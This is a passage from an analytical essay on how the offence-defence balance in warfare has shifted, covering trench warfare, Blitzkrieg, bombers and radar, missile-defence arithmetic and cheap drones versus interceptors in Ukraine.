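The subtraction is correct, but the attackers have twice the defenders' firepower in both cases, so the new rifles have not improved the attackers' position. Foch also counts a bullet fired at a man in a trench as equal to one fired at a man crossing a field. If the crossing takes three minutes, the defenders fire 3,000 rounds with the old rifles, or 1.5 per attacker, and 30,000 with the new ones, or 15 per attacker.

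Leaders had evidence against the cult of the offensive. Entrenched riflemen had already shown how well they could defend when Russia fought Turkey in 1877–78 and Japan in 1904–05, as well as in the Boer War and the American Civil War. But leaders also had evidence for the cult, because most wars inside Europe since 1815 had been short and decisive, including Bismarck's three wars and the two Balkan wars of 1912–13. Fearon suspects that later critics relied on hindsight. A general who expected another short, decisive war was wrong but not ridiculous, though Foch's arithmetic is harder to excuse.

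The first full year of trench warfare seemed to show that defenders had the advantage. In the Second Battle of Champagne, in autumn 1915, the French had three times as many men and guns as the Germans facing them, enough to break through by an old military rule of thumb, but they failed. Erich von Falkenhayn, the German chief of staff, concluded that he should provoke the French into attacking him. In 1916 he threatened Verdun, hoping for five French casualties for every two German ones. The battle lasted almost a year, and the two armies together suffered more than 700,000 casualties, split roughly equally.

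Attackers found workable methods only in 1918. That spring, German storm troops advanced behind a creeping barrage, shellfire that moved forward just ahead of them, and made the largest gains on the Western Front since the war's first month. The Allies then used tanks to cross open ground under fire. They also replaced single huge assaults, which long bombardments had always revealed in advance, with many smaller attacks along the front.

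So the attackers took about three and a half years to find an answer to strong defences. The war killed about 26 million people, half of them military, by Van Evera's count in *The Origins of the First World War*. This happened while defence had the advantage, which should have been the safe condition. Strong defences deter only those who recognise their strength, and the generals of 1914 and 1915 kept ordering attacks.

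### Armour in 1940

Tanks had helped to break the trench lines in 1918, but conquest became fast again only after Germany organised them in a new way. By 1940 it had put nearly all its armour into ten independent Panzer divisions, which could race ahead of the infantry and encircle the enemy. France had put more of its tanks into infantry units, where they moved at walking pace, and it fell in about six weeks.

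Van Evera treats this as a shift in the balance towards offence, produced by armour combined with the doctrine for using it. Fearon thinks this confuses the offence-defence balance with the balance of power. If one state works out how to use a weapon before its rivals do, it is more likely to win because the balance of power has changed. Judging the weapon itself requires asking what would happen if every state used it well. In the 1970s and 1980s, both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had large tank forces and knew how to use them, and many analysts thought the defender had the advantage on that front even without nuclear weapons.

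Whichever definition one prefers, Fearon's distinction affects how a defender can respond. The defender has to invent a countermeasure if a weapon favours attack even when both sides use it well, but can copy what works, given enough time, if the attacker has simply learned faster.

### Why larger armies can help first one side and then the other

Besides new weapons and doctrines, the size of armies can shift the balance. Napoleon's mass armies made conquest easier, but the far larger armies of 1914 produced a stalemate. Van Evera explains in a footnote that large armies help the attacker until they are big enough to cover the entire frontier, after which nobody can go round them. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart had made a similar argument in 1960 about the ratio of troops to space.

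Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this into a general model, in which an "attack surface" consists of separate avenues of attack. Each side's investment determines its coverage of each avenue, up to a maximum. A local contest success function gives the attacker's success on each avenue based on the two sides' coverage levels, and an aggregation function combines the local results into an overall one. In an invasion, the avenues are points along a front, coverage is the size of the force at each point, and overall success is the total force that breaks through.

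Let *A* be the attacker's total force, *D* the defender's, and *N* the number of points where the attack might come. *M* is the largest force that can usefully fight at one point, since beyond some density troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. *B* is the ratio of attackers to defenders needed to break through. The defender doesn't know where the blow will fall and so spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates as much as it can at as many points as it can. The expected force that breaks through is then

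E[*S*] = Σ max{0, *a*ᵢ − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*)}, where *a*ᵢ = max{0, min(*M*, *A* − *M*(*i* − 1))},

and the sum runs over all the points from *i* = 1 to *N*. The term *a*ᵢ is the attacking force at point *i*. It equals *M* at each point until the attacker runs out of troops. The defender has *D*/*N* at every point, and each unit of defenders destroys *B* units of attackers.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's example has 10 points, a breakthrough ratio of 2:1 and a maximum concentration of 1. If each side has a force of 1, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has a force of 2, the defender has 0.2 at each point. The attacker sends 1 to each of two points, loses 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 at each, and gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 through.

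| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Total that breaks through | Share of attackers that breaks through | Attackers needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 40% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | no number is enough |

As two equal sides invest more without changing their weapons, the attacking force that breaks through grows, levels off and then shrinks to nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, meaning that growing investment first favours offence and later defence.

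The last column shows why a single figure such as 3:1 can mislead. To get one unit through, the attacker needs 1.4 times the defender's force when the defender has 1, 0.9 times when the defender has 2, and 1.25 times when the defender has 4. When the defender has 5, each point has enough defenders to destroy the largest force that can fit there, so even an attacker with a hundred times the troops would fail. In general, no attack can get through once *D* reaches *N* × *M*/*B*.

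The early part of the pattern, which favours offence, depends on how one measures success. The share of attackers who get through stays at 80 per cent for forces up to 1 and falls after that. The number who get through still rises at first, because there are more attackers. Measuring success by that number makes sense if the invader needs a force of a certain size to occupy a country, but in a raid that needs only a handful of survivors, the attacker would gain much less from the first increases.

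Four conditions together are enough to produce OD-scaling, though it can also arise without them:

- Local defence superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing on an avenue that the defender covers as fully as possible.
- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every avenue that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much more coverage than the defender on at least one avenue, and to succeed there.
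- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails on every avenue, and achieves something if it succeeds on any one.

Saturation is the condition most likely to fail elsewhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence could reach saturation, but they think defence against drone swarms might. They find the same pattern in a model of undiscovered software flaws.

The invasion model is very simple. It treats every point on the front as identical and leaves out reinforcements during the battle, although moving reinforcements by rail was a large part of the defender's advantage in 1914. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that adding reinforcements and more realistic losses does not change the basic mechanism. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a much more complex model, with several dozen parameters, that predicts the same rise and fall.

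### The Maginot Line and Normandy

Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border. It did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this example to show how spending on defence can have increasing returns. A wall along half a border mostly diverts the attacker to the other half, so building the second half can be worth far more than building the first. They think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

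That is plausible but far from certain, because it assumes that France would have spent the extra money on closing the gap. If France had bought more tanks and spread them among the infantry as before, the Panzer divisions might still have moved faster than French reserves could respond. A model without reinforcements cannot show whether they would have.

The Normandy landings of June 1944 fit the model better. The Allies ran a long deception campaign so that the Germans had to guard many plausible landing places, which amounts to raising *N*. In the worked example, a defender with a force of 5 can hold 10 points against an attacker of any size. If a deception makes it guard 20 points, it has only 0.25 at each, and an attacker of equal size gets 2.5 units through.

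The Allies also concentrated their troops almost as densely as was useful, and Sword Beach, one of the five landing beaches, became congested. They had far more men than the defenders at the points of attack but suffered several times as many casualties. If both sides' armies had been much larger, the Germans could have held every likely beach more easily, while if both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything inland.

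### Does easy attack cause war?

Robert Jervis argued that easy attack makes the security dilemma worse, and Van Evera extends the argument to ten ways in which easy attack makes war more likely. One is that it increases the reward for striking first. If a surprise attack could turn a 1:2 disadvantage in forces into a 2:1 advantage, it would gain the attacker little where conquest requires 3:1, but it would decide the war where 1.5:1 is enough, and both sides would know it. Van Evera also argues that when conquest is easy, states keep more secrets, negotiate less and are more tempted to attack a rival before it grows stronger.

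On this theory, a mistaken belief that attack has the advantage is as dangerous as a true one, and Van Evera explains the outbreak of war in 1914 this way. During the July crisis Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Helmuth von Moltke, his German counterpart, told Austria that every hour of delay made things worse. Governments that believed delay was this dangerous had strong reasons to mobilise early and in secret. But, as Fearon points out, the theory's supporters had largely built it from the 1914 case, so its fit with that case is unsurprising.

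In a broader test, Fearon judges the balance in each period by how its wars were fought. He takes long wars of attrition as evidence that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that attack was strong. He then compares two periods, using data from the political scientist Jack Levy.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
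| Wars with great powers on both sides, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths among great powers in such a war | 152,000 | 39,000 |

By this measure, defence was stronger in the earlier period, when sieges dominated warfare. Yet the great powers fought each other more than three times as often then as in the later period, the reverse of what Jervis and Van Evera would predict.

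Fearon's explanation is that easy attack makes war a bigger gamble. Suppose a ruler values a share *x* of the region's territory at √*x*, which makes him averse to risk. If war is equally likely to end in total victory or total defeat, its value to him is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. He would accept a peaceful settlement for a quarter of the territory, because √0.25 is also 0.5. If a stalemate that leaves him with half is equally likely as a third outcome, the value of war rises to (1 + 0.71 + 0)/3 = 0.57, and he will hold out for 32 per cent. With two such rulers, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks from 25–75 per cent of the territory to 32–68 per cent. That leaves less room for a deal, so war becomes more likely when stalemate is a probable result.

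The fate of defeated rulers gives this some support. According to Fearon, no great-power monarch lost his throne because of a war between 1648 and the French Revolution. He also cites a study of the years 1815 to 1975 by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which 29.5 per cent of regimes that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. The share was 44 per cent among regimes that had started the war they lost.

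Van Evera replies that Fearon's logic seems sound but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers who saw easy conquest as a reason for caution. He also disagrees about the early nineteenth century, arguing that the conservative governments that defeated Napoleon restored the power of the defence by giving up mass armies, and that alliances helped to keep conquest difficult. Fearon answers that if everyone knows how to raise a mass army and nobody keeps one, the first state to raise one gains a huge advantage. He also objects to counting alliances, because a theory that includes peaceful diplomacy in its measure of defence comes close to the tautology that states which avoid war have fewer wars.

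Fearon is more convincing on definitions, but his test is weak. The two periods it compares differed in much more than military technology, including the diplomatic settlement of 1815 and the grounds on which monarchs claimed to rule, and the later one contains only four wars between great powers. Short wars may also mean only that one side was stronger. Fearon concedes that two broader facts favour the standard theory. No two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought each other directly, and in his data, 59 of the 67 wars between states from 1815 onwards were between neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea, where attack is easiest.

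*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) gives the balance a more modest role. States quarrel for many political reasons, and the balance affects whether a state with such a reason thinks it would gain by fighting. This seems about right, and it would explain why we can see the balance influencing particular decisions, such as those of July 1914, without finding a steady relation between it and the number of wars.

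### Why the middle may be worst

Even if easier attack does bring more wars, it need not leave states worse off. In Bressler and colleagues' model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. If the attacker spends *a* and the defender *d*, the attacker wins with probability *ma*/(*ma* + *d*), where *m* is the offence-defence balance. For an even chance of winning, the attacker must spend as much as the defender when *m* = 1 and three times as much when *m* = 1/3.

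When *m* is very low, a small army is enough to deter attack, so peace costs little. As *m* rises, each state has to spend more to remain safe, until war looks better than paying for deterrence. An extra soldier makes the most difference to who wins when *m* is around 1. For evenly matched forces, the attacker's gain from a small proportional increase in arms is *m*/(*m* + 1)², which is 0.25 at *m* = 1 but only 0.08 at *m* = 10, where attacking matters more than having the larger force. Beyond *m* = 1, states at war therefore spend less on arms as attack becomes easier.

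Wars also get shorter as *m* rises. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each with a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of ending in stalemate and leading to another. The expected number of operations is (*m* + 1)/*m*, which is 2 at *m* = 1 and 1.1 at *m* = 10. (One draft of the paper inverts this fraction when calculating the cost of a war, but the argument only works with the fraction as given here.) How well states do therefore follows a U-shaped curve. They do best when defence is very strong, second best when offence is very strong, and worst in between, where they pay for large armies and fight long wars.

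Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the middle of the curve. He invaded Austria with 210,000 men in 1805 and Prussia with 160,000 in 1806, and won quickly both times. Russia was harder to attack because of its distances and poor farmland, so he spent months assembling 685,000 men for the 1812 invasion. Most of them died, deserted or were captured.

The second-best outcome is less attractive than it appears in the model. Much of its benefit comes from one state eliminating the other, after which the winner needs no army. Bressler and colleagues cite the long peace that followed Japan's unification. But Hideyoshi, left with a huge, idle army, invaded Korea in 1592, and the war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The model has only two states, so it leaves out harm to a third.

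It also assumes that the losses from war are fairly small. If even a certain victory would bring greater losses than gains, neither state attacks, however large *m* is. Bressler and colleagues think this may now be true for much of the world because of nuclear weapons. This reasoning does not apply to the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would attack without expecting to gain anything.

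### Time to find an answer

In the European cases an answer did arrive. The bastion took decades, and longer for a country that had to build many of them, while the answer to the trenches took three and a half years. Armies learned to stop armoured attacks in about the same time, but with terrible losses. The Soviet Union suffered four million casualties in the second half of 1941, including three million prisoners, most of them from armies that German tanks had encircled near the front. By November it was building layered defences in front of Moscow. In 1942 its armies retreated rather than let the Germans surround them again, and at Kursk in July 1943 their deep defences held.

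None of this required a weapon that France had lacked in 1940. The Soviet army could survive repeated failures because it had hundreds of miles to retreat across. Bressler and colleagues suggest that France might have adapted too if its capital had been in Bordeaux, but Paris is in the north-east, close to the border.

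## Air attack: bombers, missiles and drones

An invading army has to fight its way to an enemy capital, and in 1941 the distance to Moscow gave the Soviet Union time to learn. Bombers can fly over the front and reach a capital on the first day of a war. In *A Fear for the Future* (1932), Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through", and he supported the claim with some arithmetic.

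To defend a large town, he said, an air force would have to divide the sky around it into sectors. Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so each sector would contain from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air. He asked the House to imagine a sector of 100 cubic miles filled with cloud and fog, and to work out how many fighters it would take to have much chance of catching the odd bomber passing through. He gave no figure, but a pilot who can see a quarter of a mile in every direction can watch about 0.065 cubic miles. Watching the whole sector at once would therefore take about 1,500 fighters.

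Baldwin concluded that the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours. He did not expect a ban to help, because countries had broken such promises in the last war and airliners could carry bombs even if every government scrapped its air force. "We have never known mankind to go back on a new invention," he said. Bostrom made the same point 87 years later when he wrote that we cannot put balls back into the urn. Baldwin expected the next great war to wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. If he had been right, the aeroplane would have been close to a black ball.

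### Finding the bombers

Baldwin's reasoning holds when pilots have to search the sky, but radar removed most of the searching. In 1935 British scientists showed that an aircraft reflects radio waves strongly enough to reveal its position, and by 1940 a chain of coastal stations could detect raids crossing the Channel. The stations faced out to sea, so 30,000 observers at a thousand posts, mostly civilian volunteers, tracked the raiders inland, according to the Royal Air Force. Headquarters in north London checked the reports and telephoned them to regional groups, which sent up the fighters. The network was called the Dowding System after Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command.

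The information was often poor. In a despatch later printed in The Gazette, the British government's official journal, Dowding admitted that radar estimates of a raid's size were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 per cent. But controllers could manage without an exact count as long as they knew roughly where the raid was and where it was going.

Fighters had improved too. In 1932 some bombers could outrun them, but within a few years designers had used the same advances in engines and airframes to make fighters faster than bombers again. British planners wanted 50 squadrons of modern fighters by March 1942 to meet a possible attack by 2,000 German bombers. The air force had only just reached that number by July 1940, when it needed them.

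The German air force made two daylight attacks on London on 15 September 1940, the best-known day of the Battle of Britain, and they were a good test of the whole arrangement. According to the historian Alfred Price's reconstruction, 22 of the 23 British squadrons that took off to meet the noon raid found it. All 28 found the afternoon raid, a success that Baldwin had said no expert in Europe would call possible.

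The weather helped the defenders. A headwind of about 90 miles an hour halved the bombers' ground speed, which gave the defenders an extra half hour to climb into position. Clouds had already delayed the noon raid, and by the time it reached London the escorting fighters had to turn back for lack of fuel. Twelve squadrons then attacked the 25 bombers, which were almost unprotected, and shot down six.

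Germany lost 56 aircraft that day in about 1,020 sorties (individual aircraft flights), or 5.5 per cent. The British claimed 185. Nine pilots from five squadrons each claimed the same bomber, which had crashed beside Victoria Station. The actual losses still mattered because an air force using ordinary explosives has to attack repeatedly, so its losses add up.

| Operation | Aircraft lost | Loss rate | Share left after ten such operations, without replacements |
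|---|---|---|---|
| German sorties, 15 September 1940 | 56 of about 1,020 | 5.5% | 57% |
| German bombers in that day's noon raid | 6 of 25 | 24% | 6% |
| US bombers, Schweinfurt and Regensburg, 17 August 1943 | 60 of 376 | 16% | 18% |
| US bombers, Schweinfurt, 14 October 1943 | 60 of 291 | 21% | 10% |

Between July and September 1940 Germany lost 621 bombers, including accidental losses. That was 45 per cent of the number it had at the end of June, according to *Strategy for Defeat*, Williamson Murray's history of the German air force. By the end of September new aircraft had brought the force to slightly more bombers than before, but trained crews were harder to replace. German intelligence had told the crews that Fighter Command was nearly finished, and on 15 September they could see that it wasn't. Two days later Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain.

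A defence against the bomber therefore came about eight years after Baldwin's speech and five years after the first radar trial, and it worked only by day. When the Germans switched to night bombing, British guns and fighters could seldom find them. In November 1940 British defences destroyed just 14 bombers out of more than 1,400. Darkness protected the attackers but made their bombing less accurate. British crews had the same trouble over Germany, where in 1941 only a third of their bombs landed within five miles of the target.

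### The same lesson over Germany

American airmen who watched the Battle of Britain blamed the German losses on weak guns, low altitude and ragged formations. They wrongly concluded that their own heavily armed bombers could cross Germany by day without escorts. In October 1942 Ira Eaker, who led the American bombers in England, wrote that his senior officers were sure 300 bombers could attack any German target and lose fewer than 4 per cent.

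On 17 August 1943 Eaker sent 376 bombers against an aircraft factory at Regensburg and ball-bearing works at Schweinfurt. He lost 60 of them, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Back to Schweinfurt* puts at four times the loss rate the force could sustain. The bombers returned to Schweinfurt on 14 October. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Black Thursday*, German fighters and anti-aircraft guns brought down 60 of 291 bombers, another 17 crashed in England or were scrapped, and 121 needed repairs. American commanders then suspended raids beyond the range of their fighter escorts.

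American crews flew a tour of 25 missions. About 36 per cent of them would finish it at a loss rate of 4 per cent per mission, and about 1 per cent would at the August rate.

The attackers needed only a few months to respond because they could use equipment they already had. From early 1944, escort fighters with extra fuel tanks flew all the way to the target. Bombers without escorts had been suffering seven times the losses of those with them. Both sides adapted even faster at night. In July 1943 British bombers dropped clouds of metal foil over Hamburg to blind German radar, and they burned down much of the city while losing only 1.5 to 2.2 per cent of their aircraft per raid. Within three weeks German controllers were sending fighters to hunt freely among the bombers, and the fighters shot down 40 in one night over and around Peenemünde on the Baltic coast.

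### One is enough

On 15 September 1940 the noon raid reached the outskirts of London without losing a bomber. The British shot down six, five of them on their way home. Baldwin had been right that the bomber would get through, but he had missed that it would have to do so repeatedly, and that a defender who steadily shot bombers down could make the effort pointless.

A bomber with a 5.5 per cent risk of being lost on each sortie lasts about 18 sorties on average, and one with a 21 per cent risk lasts about five. That difference decides the campaign if each sortie delivers a ton of bombs, as each Dornier's did in the noon raid, but it hardly matters if one sortie can destroy a city. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, some 600 times the combined bomb load of the 25 Dorniers. Britain still commemorates the day of that raid as a victory, but the same Dorniers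 carrying atomic bombs would have destroyed London.

The defender therefore has to stop nearly every weapon, where a tolerable average interception rate used to be enough. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all of 100 nuclear warheads, a defence has to stop each one with a probability of 0.9^(1/100), or 99.9 per cent. No air defence on record has come close to that rate.

### The arithmetic of interceptors

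Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for missile defence, which they take from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. If an attacker fires *A* missiles and the defender fires *D* interceptors, divided evenly among them, the expected number that hit the target is

E[*S*] = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

*P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys the missile it aims at, and *Q* is the chance that a missile hits its target if nothing stops it. The exponent *D*/*A* is the number of interceptors per missile, and the missile survives only if all of them miss.

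Values of *Q* = 1 and *P* = 0.9 are generous to both sides. With these values and two interceptors per missile, each missile has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent chance of getting past both. On average, one warhead gets through in an attack of 100, and ten get through in an attack of 1,000. If both sides multiply their forces by ten, the defence still stops the same share of missiles, but the defender loses ten cities instead of one.

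To limit the attacker to an average of one warhead getting through, the defender has to add interceptors faster than the attacker adds missiles. With these numbers, it needs *A* × log₁₀ *A* interceptors against *A* missiles.

| Warheads fired | Expected to get through, with two interceptors each | Chance that none gets through | Interceptors needed to let only one through on average |
|---|---|---|---|
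| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 37% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically zero | 40,000 |

This is why Garfinkel and Dafoe say missile defence scales in favour of offence. In their model of a land invasion, the defender can eventually fill the whole front, after which a larger attack achieves nothing. The equivalent in missile defence would be a wall of interceptors dense enough to block every path to the target. They doubt anyone could build one, because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another, and a defender can store and launch only a limited number.

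Their own example is a warship, and there the conclusion depends on whether one counts hits or damage. If two missiles are enough to sink the ship, ten hits are no worse than two. But a country has many cities, so each additional warhead can destroy another one.

The formula also overstates how well the defence works, because it assumes that one interceptor's miss doesn't make another's more likely. A decoy that fools the first interceptor will probably fool the second too. In the extreme case, where the two always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing, and ten of 100 warheads get through instead of one.

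### Retaliation instead of defence

Since neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, each made sure that it could hit back. Bostrom's paper describes the options. The United States for a time kept some nuclear bombers in the air around the clock, which was very expensive and made accidents more likely. Either side could put missiles in hardened silos, but a country with enough silos to be sure of retaliating might also have enough missiles to destroy the other side's silos in a surprise attack. Missiles on trucks were harder to find, though the Soviet Union deployed its first long-range ones only in 1985. Submarines were the best option because few people thought an attacker could find them all at once.

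When both sides rely on retaliation to deter attack, a missile defence can make things worse, because it works better against retaliation than against a first strike. Suppose one side has 200 interceptors that are 90 per cent effective. If its rival launches 1,000 warheads, the interceptors stop 180 at best, and 820 get through. But if the side with the interceptors strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of its rival's arsenal on the ground, the rival can fire only 100 warheads in return. Two interceptors can then be aimed at each warhead, and one gets through. Partly for this reason, the two superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to keep their defences very small. The United States withdrew in 2002.

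Bostrom asks what would have happened if secure retaliation had been impossible, a scenario he calls "safe first strike". He changes three facts about the world. Some technology makes missile submarines easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys other weapons over a much wider area. Launches are very hard to detect, so a country under attack cannot fire its own missiles before they are hit. Whoever struck first would then destroy the other side and escape almost unharmed, or at least believe they would, since war planners largely ignored the possibility of a nuclear winter.

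In that world, a government has less reason to wait, as a small calculation shows. Say that a country loses 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, nothing if there is peace, and 95 if it strikes first, because the victim can still retaliate. A government that cares only about its own losses would strike first only if it thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 95 per cent. If submarines are easy to find and the country would lose only 10 by striking first, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Each government also knows that its rival is making the same calculation, which raises its estimate of the danger, perhaps past the threshold.

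This is Bostrom's leading example of a Type-2a vulnerability, which arises from the incentives of powerful states. It doesn't depend on nuclear weapons being easy to make, so the difficulty of making fissile material doesn't protect against it.

The real Cold War avoided this partly because submarines are hard to find. Seawater absorbs radio waves, so radar cannot detect a submarine deep below the surface, and sound is a much less dependable way to locate one across a whole ocean. Governments deserve credit for building the submarines, but the protection depended on these physical properties of the sea. Better sensors could one day make submarines easier to find, which would weaken that protection even if nobody improved a warhead.

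### Missile defence today

The United States has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which it bought to stop a handful of missiles from North Korea. They have hit their targets in a little under 60 per cent of their tests since 1999, in conditions that the testers largely controlled. If 11 warheads arrive, the defender can fire four interceptors at each. With *P* at 0.57, the formula gives each warhead a 3.4 per cent chance of surviving, and the defender a 68 per cent chance of stopping all 11. Against the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed Russia until February 2026, the 44 interceptors would stop about 25 on average.

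In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious shield, later called Golden Dome, against attacks from any country, including Russia and China. That May he put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be ready in about three years. A central part of the plan is to station interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles in the first few minutes of flight, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys.

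This idea requires a very large number of interceptors in orbit to keep just one within reach of a given launch site, because each satellite in low orbit spends nearly all its time over oceans and other countries. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, a 2025 study by the American Physical Society, estimated that stopping a rapid salvo of ten modern North Korean missiles would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 per missile. If the attacker put ten more missiles in the same area, the defender would need roughly another 16,000.

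In May 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that smaller constellations, which could stop one or two North Korean missiles, would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even after allowing for cheaper rockets. The cost-exchange ratio, which compares what an attacker pays for one more weapon with what the defender pays to stop it, therefore heavily favours the attacker. Even at the lowest estimate, the defender spends about $80 billion for each missile it can stop, far more than any missile costs.

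A partial defence may still be worth having. It could stop a missile launched by accident, or make a small nuclear power less sure that its threat would work. But it would not let a country ignore a large arsenal, and its rivals may respond by building more missiles, which is cheaper than defending against them.

### Cheap drones, expensive missiles

Drones have made the cost of defence a problem in conventional war too. In September 2022 Russia began to attack Ukraine with the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that flies slowly to preset coordinates and explodes. Most estimates of its production cost are between $20,000 and $50,000. A modern interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. If the drone costs $35,000, a defender who fires one Patriot missile at it spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker.

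That comparison leaves out what the drone would have hit. Spending $4 million to save a power station is sensible, however cheap the drone, if the defender has nothing cheaper to fire. Numbers are the more serious constraint. On the night of 6–7 September 2025 Russia sent 810 drones and decoys, by the count of Ukraine's air force. Lockheed Martin delivered only about 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in the whole of that year. (In January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise output to 2,000 a year, but over seven years.)

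Ukraine therefore keeps its Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, and deals with drones by jamming their navigation or shooting them down with machine guns, helicopters and other cheap weapons. Its air force said it stopped 747 of the 810 drones that September night, or 92 per cent, but only four of the 13 missiles. The drone figure includes decoys and drones that jamming sent astray, and people outside Ukraine cannot easily check it.

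At an interception rate of 92 per cent, three drones would have got through when Russia sent 40 in a night, as it did in the early months. When it sends 810, 63 get through. As the missile formula would predict, the number of explosions has grown even though the defence has maintained or improved its interception rate.

Israel has had better results, with richer allies and more expensive weapons. In April 2024 Iran launched about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at it. The Israeli military said that it and its partners stopped 99 per cent, and that no drone or cruise missile reached Israeli territory. A former financial adviser to the military put the cost of that night at more than $1 billion. In June 2025 Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones in twelve days. Israel reported stopping over 99 per cent of the drones but about 86 per cent of the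 missiles, and some 30 people died. Distance helped a great deal against the drones, which take hours to fly from Iran. Aircraft could intercept them over Jordan, Syria and Iraq, a buffer that Ukraine lacks.

Interceptor drones have turned out to be the cheapest defence against other drones. During 2025 Ukrainian firms began to mass-produce small, fast interceptors that an operator steers into a Shahed by camera. Each costs roughly $2,000 to $5,000. In July President Zelensky set a target of making 1,000 a day.

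These interceptors shift the cost-exchange ratio in the defender's favour even if they often miss. Suppose each costs $3,000 and hits half the time, and the crew launches another only after a miss. Stopping a $35,000 drone then takes two interceptors on average, or $6,000. With a hit rate of 30 per cent, it costs $10,000. These figures leave out radars, crews and training, and they assume there is time for another try, but the gap between them and the price of the drone is wide. Russia has responded with faster, jet-powered versions of the Shahed, which are harder to catch and cost more to build.

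Cheap interceptors arrived in large numbers about three years after the first Shahed attacks. As with radar, the defenders needed both a new weapon and a network to show the weapon's operators where to look.

### Could defenders fill the sky?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that drone swarms might help attackers at first and defenders later as the swarms grow. Their longer paper explains that, unlike a missile, a defensive drone can hover in place, coordinate closely with nearby drones and deal with several attackers in turn. A defender with enough of them might cover every approach to a target, which looked impossible with missiles. They called this plausible but far from certain, and added that it would matter less if defenders relied mainly on guns or other weapons.

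The war in Ukraine is not yet a clear test, because most Shaheds fly preset routes and do not coordinate as a swarm, and most interceptors are single-use and hit only one target. So far, the number of drones getting through has risen with the number launched, which fits the early part of the curve, where growth helps the attacker.

By a rough estimate, enough interceptors to protect all of Ukraine from an attack by 800 drones would cost around $4 billion. If a team with interceptors can protect everything within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres, then Ukraine's roughly 600,000 square kilometres would require about 850 teams. The attacker can send all its drones past any one team, so in the worst case each team must be able to stop all 800 by itself. At two interceptors per drone, each team would need 1,600, and the country would need about 1.4 million in total, at $3,000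 each.

This is about the price of 1,000 Patriot missiles, so a country at war could conceivably pay it. The estimate is pessimistic in that a drone on its way to a distant city passes several teams, any of which might stop it. But it is also optimistic, because a person has to steer each interceptor, and no team could fly hundreds in the few minutes before the drones had passed. Until interceptors can guide themselves, defenders will be shorter of operators than of interceptors. It would be far easier to saturate the area around a single warship or power station with interceptors than to saturate a whole country, although attackers would then look for a less well defended target.

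The number of interceptors needed for saturation also grows with the size of the attack. If Russia sent 8,000 drones in a night, the same calculation would give 14 million interceptors at a cost of $40 billion, while the drones would cost $280 million. The defender still benefits from having a finite front, as on land, but an air attack can concentrate on one part of it far more densely than an army can.

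### Have drones changed the balance?

Many scholars doubt that drones have transformed war. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara and colleagues studied the conflicts in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones had seemed to overwhelm tanks and air defences. They argue that air war has long been a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones face the same constraints as other aircraft. Large drones are slow and fairly easy to detect. Drones did well in these conflicts where the defender's radars and missiles were old, badly organised or badly operated. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones later fitted this pattern. They destroyed many Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, then largely disappeared from the front once Russia had set up its air defences properly.

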